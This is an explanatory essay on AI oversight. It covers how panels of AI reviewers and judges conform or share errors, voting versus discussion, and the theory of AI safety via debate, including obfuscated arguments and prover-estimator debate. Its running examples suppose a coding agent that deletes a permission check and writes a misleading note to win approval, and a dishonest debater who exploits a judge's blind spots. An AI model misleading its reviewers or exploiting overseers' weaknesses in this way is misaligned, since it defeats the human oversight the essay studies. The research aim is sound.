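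The theory assumes that once a model has settled on a concept, its answer no longer depends on the question or on the messages it has read. It therefore doesn't cover a reviewer who starts to write an approval, goes back to the code and finds the old route. The first two results also hold only in the limit, as the number of identical models or similar answers grows. Settling on the majority answer does harm only when the majority is wrong, and in Estornell and Liu's tests, ordinary discussion usually did better than a single model. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 53% for GPT-3.5 alone to 88% for six copies in discussion. But the tests also found a pull toward the majority. The experimenters showed a model eleven answers and varied how many of them gave a randomly chosen answer. The more often that answer appeared, the more likely the model was to repeat it.

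Under this theory, a single wrong answer among mostly correct ones should lose unless it counts for much more than the others. If C finds A's message twenty times as likely when the check was redundant as when it was not, that message outweighs four dissenting messages that each favor the old route by 2 to 1, since together they come to only 16 to 1. A might also appeal to a misconception the others already share, so that their own answers reinforce the error.

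Choi and colleagues reach a milder conclusion in *Debate or Vote* (2025). In their model, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from one round to the next, which makes the belief a martingale. Some discussions lead the group into error and others correct it, but these effects cancel out on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) attributes this to symmetry, meaning that similar agents share information equally. Its method breaks the symmetry by having the other agents support a leader, which is meant to steer the group toward the right answer. A persuasive participant also breaks the symmetry, but may steer the group toward a wrong answer.

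### What changes when reviewers give reasons

People in the cascade models see only one another's choices, whereas AIs also write out their reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in 1992 that credible, costless communication leads people to the right outcome, and they deliberately studied the case in which people learn least from one another. In their 2021 survey, they add that the group eventually learns the truth if everyone can see the earlier evidence as well as the choices. In the queue of eleven, if each reviewer honestly reported what it had found, the last reviewer could count all eleven findings and would err only 7.8% of the time, the same rate as the separate voters.

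A reason that others can check is even more useful. If B writes that the old route skips the deleted check, C can look at the code, and once C has confirmed it, the number of approvals should not matter. If each of the eleven reviewers had an independent 70% chance of spotting the route and could prove it to the others, they would all miss it in fewer than two cases in a million, even with no reward for disagreeing.

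But this works only for faults, which a reviewer can prove by pointing to them, and not for showing that a change is safe. A claim like "An earlier check covers the same cases" summarizes a search that the reader would have to repeat, so the reasons for a wrong approval often take the most work to check. Readers may also not try to check them. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) suggests that weaker agents can defer to a consensus instead of engaging with the evidence, although the less frequent reversals of a wrong consensus did the most for accuracy. And if B makes up its mind before it has reasoned much, as Batra and colleagues' forced answers suggest can happen, its reasons may only repeat A's in different words, and C would then read two arguments that rest on one examination.

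A rational cascade is easy to break. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much it helps if independent evidence occasionally becomes public. When private evidence is right 75% of the time, the chance of settling on the correct choice is 81% without any public evidence. It rises to 86% if about one new piece of evidence appears for every 1,000 decisions, and to 98% with ten per 1,000. A few published audits might therefore help a great deal, but only if readers know how little evidence lies behind the consensus, because naïve readers would be too confident for a few audits to sway them.

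### What must be true of AI readers

The cascade model applies to AIs only if each AI sees earlier verdicts before committing to its own, those verdicts can outweigh its own evidence, and it cannot or does not recover the evidence behind them. One persuasive participant can sway the rest only if they also give a confident argument more weight than its accuracy deserves.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measured how nine models weigh other people's choices. Each model received one private clue and the choices of one to three advisers, all with a stated reliability. A weight of 1 would be ideal. When the clue and the advisers were 70% reliable, the models gave their own clue a weight of 0.85 and each adviser about 0.71. In a tie, they followed their own clue 61% of the time. Two advisers who both contradicted the clue would still outweigh it, by 1.42 to 0.85. If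 the reviewers in the queue broke ties as these models did, they would settle on the wrong verdict about 23% of the time.

When the clue and the advisers were only 55% reliable, the models gave each adviser a weight of about 1.55, compared with 0.81 for their own clue. At those weights, one earlier choice would be enough to override a reviewer's own evidence, so the first speaker could determine the whole group's answer. This is worrying because overseers may need help most when the evidence is weak. But the 55% test was about a legal case and the 70% test about an investment, so the subject may explain part of the difference. The advisers also gave no reasons, and the models did not have to work out whether one adviser had copied another.

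Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, tested a chain in which four agents with different roles assessed invented credit applications in turn. The larger models, all older open models, agreed more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier decision. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the first decision was passed down the chain, but copies of one model might have agreed anyway. The effect of order is better evidence of influence, because a shared blind spot would not depend on who went first. Rearranging the same four roles changed a larger model's approval rate by at least 14 percentage points, and the variation disappeared when the agents voted separately.

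Even a large group may not be safe from a persuasive member. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites a classical result that a growing group learns the truth only if no single member remains too influential. That result assumes that people take in everything they are exposed to, but the paper argues that AI agents don't, because their attention is limited and they give more of it to prominent sources. If so, Reviewer A could have far more influence than we would expect from a diagram of who reads whom.

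## The case for separate judgments over discussion

Reviewer A cannot sway a reviewer that has not read its verdict. People who hold the third view would therefore collect every verdict before any reviewer reads another's, draw the reviewers from different models, and count the votes. Reviewer A then has one vote in three, however well it writes. The drawback is that the reviewers learn nothing from one another, so the case for separate judgments depends on how much they would have learned and on whether their mistakes are independent.

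### Why a majority can outdo its members

The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on juries in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each juror is right with the same probability, which is more than one half. If the jurors err independently, a majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. For three jurors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability

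0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are.

The theorem also implies that larger juries do worse when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time. Separate judgments keep reviewers from swaying one another, but the coding agent can still mislead them through the work they review. In the refund example, the agent wrote a note calling the deleted check redundant, and all three reviewers read it. If the note is convincing enough to mislead most reviewers, adding more of them makes a wrong approval more likely.

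In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues extend the theorem to questions with several possible answers, where the right answer needs only to be the most popular one. Their guarantee applies once the number of voters exceeds K/Δ², where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. With four answers and a lead of ten percentage points, that means more than 400 voters, though the paper also gives a sharper result for small groups.

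### How much of the gain comes from voting

Cooperative discussion usually ends in a vote, so some of its success may be due to the vote. To separate the effects of voting and discussion, Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small model answer questions alone and counted the answers as votes. They then let the copies discuss for two, three or five rounds and counted again. The questions came from seven sets, ranging from arithmetic to professional medicine.

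A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the immediate vote and 73.8% for the best form of discussion. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The contrast was sharpest in arithmetic, where one copy of Qwen was right 81.4% of the time and the immediate vote 99.0%. When every copy could read all the others, accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. The copies' mistakes differed enough that a vote removed nearly all of them, but discussion then overturned many correct majorities.

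In Du and colleagues' arithmetic test, by contrast, discussion did much better than a vote. Voting improved on a single copy by just two points, which suggests that the copies were mostly making the same mistakes, and voting cannot correct those. Discussion also did slightly better in one of Choi and colleagues' own tests, in which agents playing different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, answered medical questions. They scored 84.2% after discussion and 82.4% in an immediate vote. None of these groups included a participant trying to mislead the others, so the results concern ordinary mistakes.

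### People and AIs judging the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared voting and discussion among judges who had just read an adversarial debate. They analyzed 507 judgments by people and more than 75,000 by AIs.

The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each question paired a true statement with a plausible false one. In one question, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government had only funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false statement. About half the judges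 started with a broad false belief like this. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued over three rounds, one for each statement. The judges chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after reading the arguments.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% of them moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% moved the other way. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Having an opponent therefore helped, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People who began with the false broad belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong answer.

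After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people a different question on the same topic, and 58.4% of their answers were right, which was not significantly better than guessing. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges, but judges were that confident in only about a quarter of their judgments.

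Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had little to add. The small models' answers also depended heavily on which argument came first. With an instruction to hold the true broad belief, Gemma was right 94.8% of the time when the true argument came first and 29.3% when it came second.

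Carro and colleagues instructed half of their AI judges to hold the false broad belief, so that those judges started out wrong. Debate helped some models correct themselves, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. GPT-5.2's average barely changed because opposite shifts in the two groups cancelled out. After reading the same debates, its judges with the true belief improved from 86.4% to 99.5%, while those with the false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, so each group moved further toward the belief it started with.

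### Voting, free discussion and forced agreement

Carro and colleagues formed panels of three after the judging, from people who had read the same debate, and counted their answers as votes. The majority's accuracy was 43.1% before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 65.3%. Much of this improvement came from the debate, since the individual judges in these panels gained a net 13 percentage points and majority voting increased that gain to 19.

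Some of the same people then discussed the question with one another for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person talked with two AI judges that had taken opposite sides. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could also be chance. Discussion made people more confident in both conditions but did not reliably make them more accurate.

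The AI panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, split by a majority of one. In a panel of three, two judges held the true broad belief and the third held the false one, or the reverse. Carro and colleagues ran both versions equally often, so the design itself put accuracy near 50%, and only the differences between methods are informative. After reading the debate and deciding alone, the judges either voted, discussed freely and then gave individual verdicts, or discussed under an instruction to reach consensus.

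With three judges, a simple vote was right 53.8% of the time and a confidence-weighted vote 55.3%. Accuracy was 50.0% after free discussion and 44.0% after forced consensus, though the free discussion figure counts individual judges while the others count whole panels. Forced consensus was significantly worse than the other three methods. Free discussion was significantly worse than the weighted vote but not significantly worse than the simple vote. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy under any method tested at both sizes.

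Forced consensus lowered accuracy almost entirely in panels where most judges held the true belief. After the debate, the majority in these panels was right 92.55% of the time, but the agreed verdict was right only 81.91% of the time. Panels with a false majority stayed near 8%, so requiring agreement corrected hardly any wrong verdicts. Some of the drop reflects the scoring, which counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong. If those panels were divided evenly between the two kinds, they would explain about four of the nearly eleven points lost, or about eight if they all had true majorities.

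Judges in the minority gave way far more often than judges in the majority. In free discussion among three identical judges, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. Under forced consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges also gave way more often when they were right, which makes this conformity more harmful. Those with the true belief abandoned the correct answer in 25.8% of cases, even though they had reported slightly more confidence, while those with the false belief adopted the correct answer in only 17.7%.

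The pattern reversed when the panel mixed five different models. Correct minority judges then gave up the right answer in 18.7% of cases, and mistaken ones adopted it in 25.8%. With seven judges, the gap was wider, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion also raised accuracy in the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy in panels of seven identical judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

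These comparisons are weaker evidence than the percentages make them seem. The difference between correct and mistaken minorities in identical panels was not statistically significant, and the reversal in mixed panels was significant only with seven judges. The beliefs were also instructions in the prompt, which told each judge to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that changed its mind may therefore have been weighing two conflicting instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges with the false belief may simply have followed their instruction more firmly.

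Unlike the identical panels, the mixed panels also gave each judge a persona with traits such as religion, gender and political affiliation, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. Carro and colleagues call the panel results preliminary. They did not test voting in mixed panels, the arrangement the third view recommends.

### How many votes a panel really has

The main objection to this view comes from other researchers' tests of voting among different models. The jury theorem requires independent errors, but AI judges tend to be wrong on the same cases even when they never communicate.

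Suppose that n judges err equally often and that r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Write v for the variance of one judge's errors. The average error of n independent judges has variance v/n, but with correlation r the variance becomes (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The panel's average is therefore only as steady as that of a smaller number of independent judges, called its effective number of votes:

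n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Batra and colleagues' calculation for three agents is a special case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. When the models chose the better of two answers, their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the effective number was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52 ≈ 2

Adding judges hardly helps. At the same correlation of 0.44, a hundred judges would count as 2.24 independent judges, and no panel could exceed 1/0.44, or about 2.27.

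Kohli's main test asked the judges whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

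The panel did better than its average member, which was right about 67.5% of the time, but no better than its best member, at 71.8%. In three further tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. The comparison with the best judge counts less against the panel than it appears to, because nobody can identify that judge without already having right answers to check against.

Other audits in 2026 found widely varying correlations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared small open models with leading commercial ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on a panel of 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, collected repeated verdicts from a single model. The last two rows below show the formula applied to five such verdicts.

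| Source | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six commercial and five open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations from several model families | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Five verdicts from one Qwen3 model | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
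| Yang and colleagues | Five verdicts from one MiniMax model | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |

Asking the same model again adds the least. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one verdict and 48.2% with a majority of five. Voting can't correct an error that a judge makes every time. In Choi and colleagues' tests, copies of one model gained far more from voting on arithmetic, probably because they made different mistakes on each attempt.

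Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they still tend to make the same errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three of Google's Gemini models. In *SynthAVE*, model family made more difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

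Capability seems to be part of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more errors, and so do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and warns that this is happening just as people rely more on AI oversight. The reason is unclear, though the second paper's tests suggest that harder questions are not the main cause.

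Choosing judges that make different mistakes can help. Hossain and colleagues' mix of strong and weak models had the highest number of effective votes of any panel they compared on the same cases. It was also the most accurate on a set of safety questions, at 71.3%. But on general questions, the three strong models on their own were more accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mix. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 models had only about two effective votes. They also built panels of five or seven from the most accurate models and replaced at most two members with lower-ranked ones. This raised a related measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

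The effective number of votes measures lost information. As Hossain and colleagues point out, it does not predict how accurate a majority will be, or mean that two judges could replace nine. *SynthAVE*'s panel had only 2.6 effective votes but still beat each of its 21 members. A low average correlation can also be falsely reassuring, because if some of the judges share a weakness, the average can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. A persuasive argument aimed at that weakness could win several votes at once, even though the judges never influence one another.

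### Whether a second model catches confident mistakes

A panel would still be valuable if other models caught one model's most confident errors, which that model is least likely to flag itself. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which read a piece of work and return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. They took each decision model's 84 most confident errors on graded criteria, such as the quality of an essay, and looked at how three ordinary language models had judged the same cases.

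The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. They repeated the Decider's wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%. Combining judges into juries never clearly improved on the most accurate single judge.

Disagreement about the right answer may explain part of this. Of the 72 Jev errors in test sets with several human raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Even so, the results show that a judge with a different design does not necessarily make different mistakes.

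*JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking a factual claim against a source, rather than trusting a panel's approval, when the panel's judges are likely to share a blind spot. For the refund change, this would mean running the code or tracing the old route, however the judges voted.

This makes separate voting a weak defense against an argument that each reviewer would have accepted alone. Discussion is still not a better choice, because reading peers' answers added to the shared errors in Batra and colleagues' experiment.

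### What a lone correct reviewer cannot do

Suppose only Reviewer B finds the old route to the refund function. If the reviewers vote separately, the change passes two to one, and B cannot show the others what it found.

The loss is greatest when a fault is hard to find. If each of eleven reviewers has an independent 20% chance of spotting it, a majority will spot it only 1.2% of the time, but at least one reviewer will do so 91.4% of the time. A majority vote discards almost all of those discoveries. Letting any reviewer block a change would keep them, but if each reviewer independently objects to 5% of safe changes, 43% of safe changes would be blocked too.

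Choi and colleagues tested how much better a discussion could do if any copy that gave the right answer kept it until the end. Average accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B reached 82.9% after five rounds, compared with 76.9% for an immediate vote. No real group could follow this rule, because it requires knowing which answers are right. When copies instead kept any answer that matched the majority, the discussion's accuracy improved to about 76%, still slightly below the vote.

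Discussion may help most when one participant knows much more than another. When Yang and colleagues paired weak judges with strong ones, accuracy rose by 24 to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But their software recorded a default answer whenever it could not read a judge's first response, and they did not log how often this happened, so they decline to attribute the gain to the discussion.

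Voting also requires answers that can be matched and counted. Choi and colleagues could not apply a simple vote to written summaries, because no two were the same. Much of what overseers need from AI reviewers is also free-form writing, such as an explanation of what might go wrong with a research plan.

A compromise is to collect the verdicts separately and then pass on only the objections, without revealing who approved or how many did. Anthropic's code-review agents already work somewhat like this. Reviewer B could report the old route, and the others would have to examine it before the change went through. This works well for a fault that takes a minute to confirm. If it takes hours, the others must again decide whether to believe a colleague, and a confident false alarm could persuade them as easily as a confident but wrong approval, stopping a good change.

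## When the truth is easier to argue than a falsehood

Adversarial debate also depends on how much work it takes to confirm an objection. Much of the theory is about when the judge can confirm objections with little enough work for the truth to win, assuming both debaters argue as well as they can.

### Judging a debate by its most persuasive answer

Kovařík and Carey (2019) treat this as a mathematical question in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* In their model, both debaters know everything relevant. Each gives an answer, they take turns arguing, and the judge forms a belief. The debater whose answer is closer to that belief wins. The answer that wins under best play is the most persuasive one available, and the debate's error is the distance between that answer and the truth. Kovařík and Carey normally rate a debate design by the largest error it allows in any possible world.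 The debaters' motives don't affect this rating, because each debater gives the answer the judge will end up believing, whether or not it is true.

"(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?" gets definite results for a simple case called a feature debate. The world is a list of elementary facts, or features, and the debaters take turns revealing one. They don't lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge knows in advance how likely each fact is and updates perfectly, but can hear only a fixed number of facts. Any error must therefore come from the debaters' choice of which true facts to reveal.

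Suppose three routes lead to the shop's refund function, and the change is safe only if all three have a permission check. The judge initially thinks each route is 90% likely to have one, so the change is 73% (0.9³) likely to be safe. Alice argues that it is safe, Bob argues that it is not, and each may reveal one fact. If the old route has no check, Alice reveals that another route does, which raises the judge's estimate to 81%. Bob then reveals that the old route has none, so the estimate drops to zero and the judge correctly sides with him. If all three routes have checks, Alice again raises the estimate to 81%, but Bob has nothing damaging to reveal, so the judge correctly sides with Alice.

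If there are fifty routes and all of them have been checked, the judge's first estimate is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Alice has to reveal 44 routes to bring the estimate above 50%, while Bob only has to avoid mentioning any. If Alice has fewer than 44 turns, the judge rejects a safe change. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

True facts can also mislead when there is evidence on both sides. Suppose that ten independent facts each double the odds that the change is safe, and two others each divide those odds by four. If the judge starts at even odds and hears everything, the odds of safety are

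2¹⁰ / 4² = 1,024 / 16 = 64 to 1

If each debater may reveal only two facts, Alice multiplies the odds by 4 and Bob divides them by 16. The judge ends up at 1 to 4, a 20% chance of safety, even though neither debater has said anything false. With a limit of four facts each, the odds are even, and with five they are 2 to 1 in Alice's favor. Under the two-fact limit, even a debater who knows the true odds does best to answer "20%" at the start, because the judge will end up there.

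### How much the judge has to hear

If a question depends on no more facts than each debater may state, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of those facts without the other's help. If the question depends on even one more fact, this guarantee can fail. Kovařík and Carey construct such questions for which the most persuasive answer is as wrong as possible.

The judge needs to hear less when the facts differ in importance. If the debaters state their strongest independent facts first, the judge can limit how much each unstated fact could matter. Once Alice has stated a fact that only doubles the odds, none of her remaining facts can more than double them. In another version, each fact can matter at most half as much as the one before it, and the debaters reveal facts one binary digit at a time. After 25 rounds, the error is at most 1/32 of the full range.

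Some questions never settle in this way. Suppose a light is off at first, and the judge has to say whether it is on now. The debaters may reveal who has pressed the switch. The judge thinks any given person is unlikely to have pressed it, so each newly revealed press reverses the judge's confident opinion, and whoever speaks last wins. The argument about the kitten and the donuts had the same structure.

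A debater can also stall. Bob might correctly point out that one route has no permission check, and Alice then has to spend a turn explaining that the route is closed to customers. If each objection takes one turn to raise and three to answer, the judge may run out of patience while several still look serious.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the order of speaking. If the outcome depends heavily on the order, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. But passing the test proves little, since the judge in the two-fact example ends up at 20% whoever goes first.

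Feature debates lack much of what made the halving game work. Alice could be caught in that game because she had to state totals for hundreds of refunds at once, and each total was a claim Bob could attack. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are critical to debate's success. When debaters can only select evidence, an opponent may add little. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a successor to the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. When the judge did not learn during the experiment, a lone consultant misled it more often as the consultant became more capable, while accuracy under debate held steady. But averaging the judge's verdicts over random selections of the image did almost as well as debate. When the experimenters trained the judge too, debate was about as effective as consultancy.

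### A flaw that neither debater can find

A debater can know that a high-level claim is false without knowing which part of it is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice falsely claims that a large number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has run a quick test that shows the number is not prime without revealing any of its factors, so he knows that at least one of her assertions is false. To say which, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for the product of two large primes.

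The rules of recursive debate still require Bob to pick a range. He guesses, and since most of the ranges contain no factor, he probably picks one that Alice is right about. She divides it again, he guesses again, and eventually the judge checks a single number, finds it is not a factor, and rules for Alice. Her argument is obfuscated, meaning both debaters know it has a flaw but neither can find it.

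Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 2%. The judge would have to check 500 steps for an even chance. Bob's choices are no better than random, so he doesn't improve these odds. If the debate narrows down to a single step, as in the halving game, the chance that it ends on the false one is one in a thousand.

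Bob can still tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument of 1,000 steps, and checking a few steps hardly helps the judge tell the two situations apart. Twenty random checks always come out clean if the argument is correct, and 98% of the time if it has one flaw. A judge who started at even odds should therefore end up only

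1 / (1 + 0.98) = 50.5%

sure that the argument is correct. If the judge's policy is to trust long arguments that survive a few checks, Alice can win with false ones. If the policy is to distrust them, she loses with true ones.

In the prime number example, Bob can make his case by explaining the quick test to the judge. He couldn't do this if his confidence came from having seen thousands of similar problems, because he can't break that experience down into steps. Random checks also work well when a false conclusion requires many errors. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were false, a judge who checked 20 at random would find at least one false step about 88% of the time.

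Barnes and colleagues encountered obfuscated arguments in debates between people about physics. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every question they were studying, but they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer from such experience that debaters are likely to drift toward obfuscation in some settings.

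Their earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument. For a code change, that would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate was attractive because it didn't require that work.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits it into parts. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each part being true. Alice then picks a part and claims that Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that part further, and Bob's probabilities for the new pieces imply a new probability for the part.

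Suppose Bob first gave the part a probability of 60% and Alice called that too low. If the new pieces imply 90%, she gains 0.3 times a weight that grows each round. If they imply 50%, she loses 0.1 times that weight. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice splits a false claim into ten parts and neither of them knows which one is false, Bob can say that exactly one part is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she splits that part into ten pieces in the same way, he gives each piece a 1% chance of being false and is off by about 0.01. Alice gains very little, because she cannot point to anything that Bob has badly misjudged.

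A dishonest Bob can raise the same vague doubts about a true argument. Whether this works depends on how much of the argument can be wrong before its conclusion fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. If there are 60 studies, 40 favor the drug, and at least ten of those would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. To deny the conclusion outright, Bob has to claim that the favorable studies have, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong. Alice can then pick a sound study that he doubts this much and show that he was off by 25 percentage points. Against a proof in which all 1,000 steps must hold, Bob needs a doubt of only 0.1% per step, and Alice can never show that he was off by more than 0.1 percentage points.

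The stability condition expresses this difference. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, however the errors are linked. For the drug, ρ is 4, because a one-in-four chance of error in each part can be enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty. For the proof, ρ is 1,000 if Alice presents all the steps at once. An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each part and corrects the theorem.

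The theorem has two halves. Completeness concerns an honest prover who knows the answer to every part of a stable argument. If the argument goes through d levels of splitting, this prover can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does. Soundness concerns dishonest provers. For every prover there is an estimator, using a comparable amount of computation, that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

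(share of questions answered correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more. A prover that is right half the time can therefore count on little more than half of what an honest one is guaranteed. Soundness does not require stability. A prover with an unstable or obfuscated argument may lose when it is right, but it cannot profit, on average, from being wrong.

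The honest prover's guaranteed reward is small. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, it is only 1/4⁴, or 1/256, so η has to be much smaller than that. The theorem's bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η² and exponentially with the number of parts in each split. Splitting claims into ten parts instead of five multiplies the bound by about 65,000. The protocol saves the most work, compared with checking the whole argument, when the number of parts is much larger than ρ, but adding parts raises the bound.

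The protocol rejects some true arguments because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. But Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, and training should reward her for finding it. For a code change, she might offer many tests, none of them decisive on its own. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is natural to distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. That is reasonable for drug trials, but security is harder because a single route without a check makes the refund change unsafe, and it is not obvious that a stable argument for its safety exists.

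### When a debater knows where the judge goes wrong

These guarantees assume that the judge gets the last, easy question right. Even a feature debate can go wrong if the judge starts with mistaken beliefs. In the example with three routes, a judge who thought each route only 70% likely to have a check would, after hearing Alice's one fact, think the change only 49% likely to be safe and reject it, even though it is safe.

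Recursive debate can let a much rarer mistake decide the outcome. Suppose the judge of the 1,024 refunds has a blind spot for 1% of the entries, about ten in all, and accepts any figure Alice gives for them. Alice, who still claims $100 too much, puts the whole $100 into one of those entries. Bob plays perfectly, picking the false half ten times in a row, and this leads the judge to that entry, where the judge believes Alice. If the judge instead misread one entry in a hundred at random, Alice would win only 1% of the time, and a second reading would usually expose her.

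Longer arguments give her more opportunities, because the judge also has to decide whether the parts of a claim really add up to the whole. One wrong ruling is enough. Once the judge accepts a faulty split, Alice can defend parts that are all true. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of faulty splits and Alice makes one at each of ten levels, at least one gets through 18% of the time, assuming independent errors. If she can choose among 20 splits at each level and can predict the judge's rulings, the chance that she finds one that works is

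1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Bob can object to the split every time, but the same judge rules on his objection.

AI judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues examined 20 combinations of models and formats, and in 14 of them at least 70% of the judge's errors were of this kind. Kenton and colleagues found that training against an AI judge teaches a model to exploit such errors, though adding an opponent reduces this exploitation.

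People have consistent weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used needless jargon, extra length, fallacious reasoning or another style designed to exploit a bias. This moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so these debates fail Kovařík and Carey's test.

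The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of an ordinary rhetorical trick, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The tricks also worked for whichever side used them, so the effects might cancel out if both sides did. A bias favors the false side when that side can exploit it more, as with Alice's choice of entry, where an honest debater has no error to hide.

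### Designing for a fallible judge

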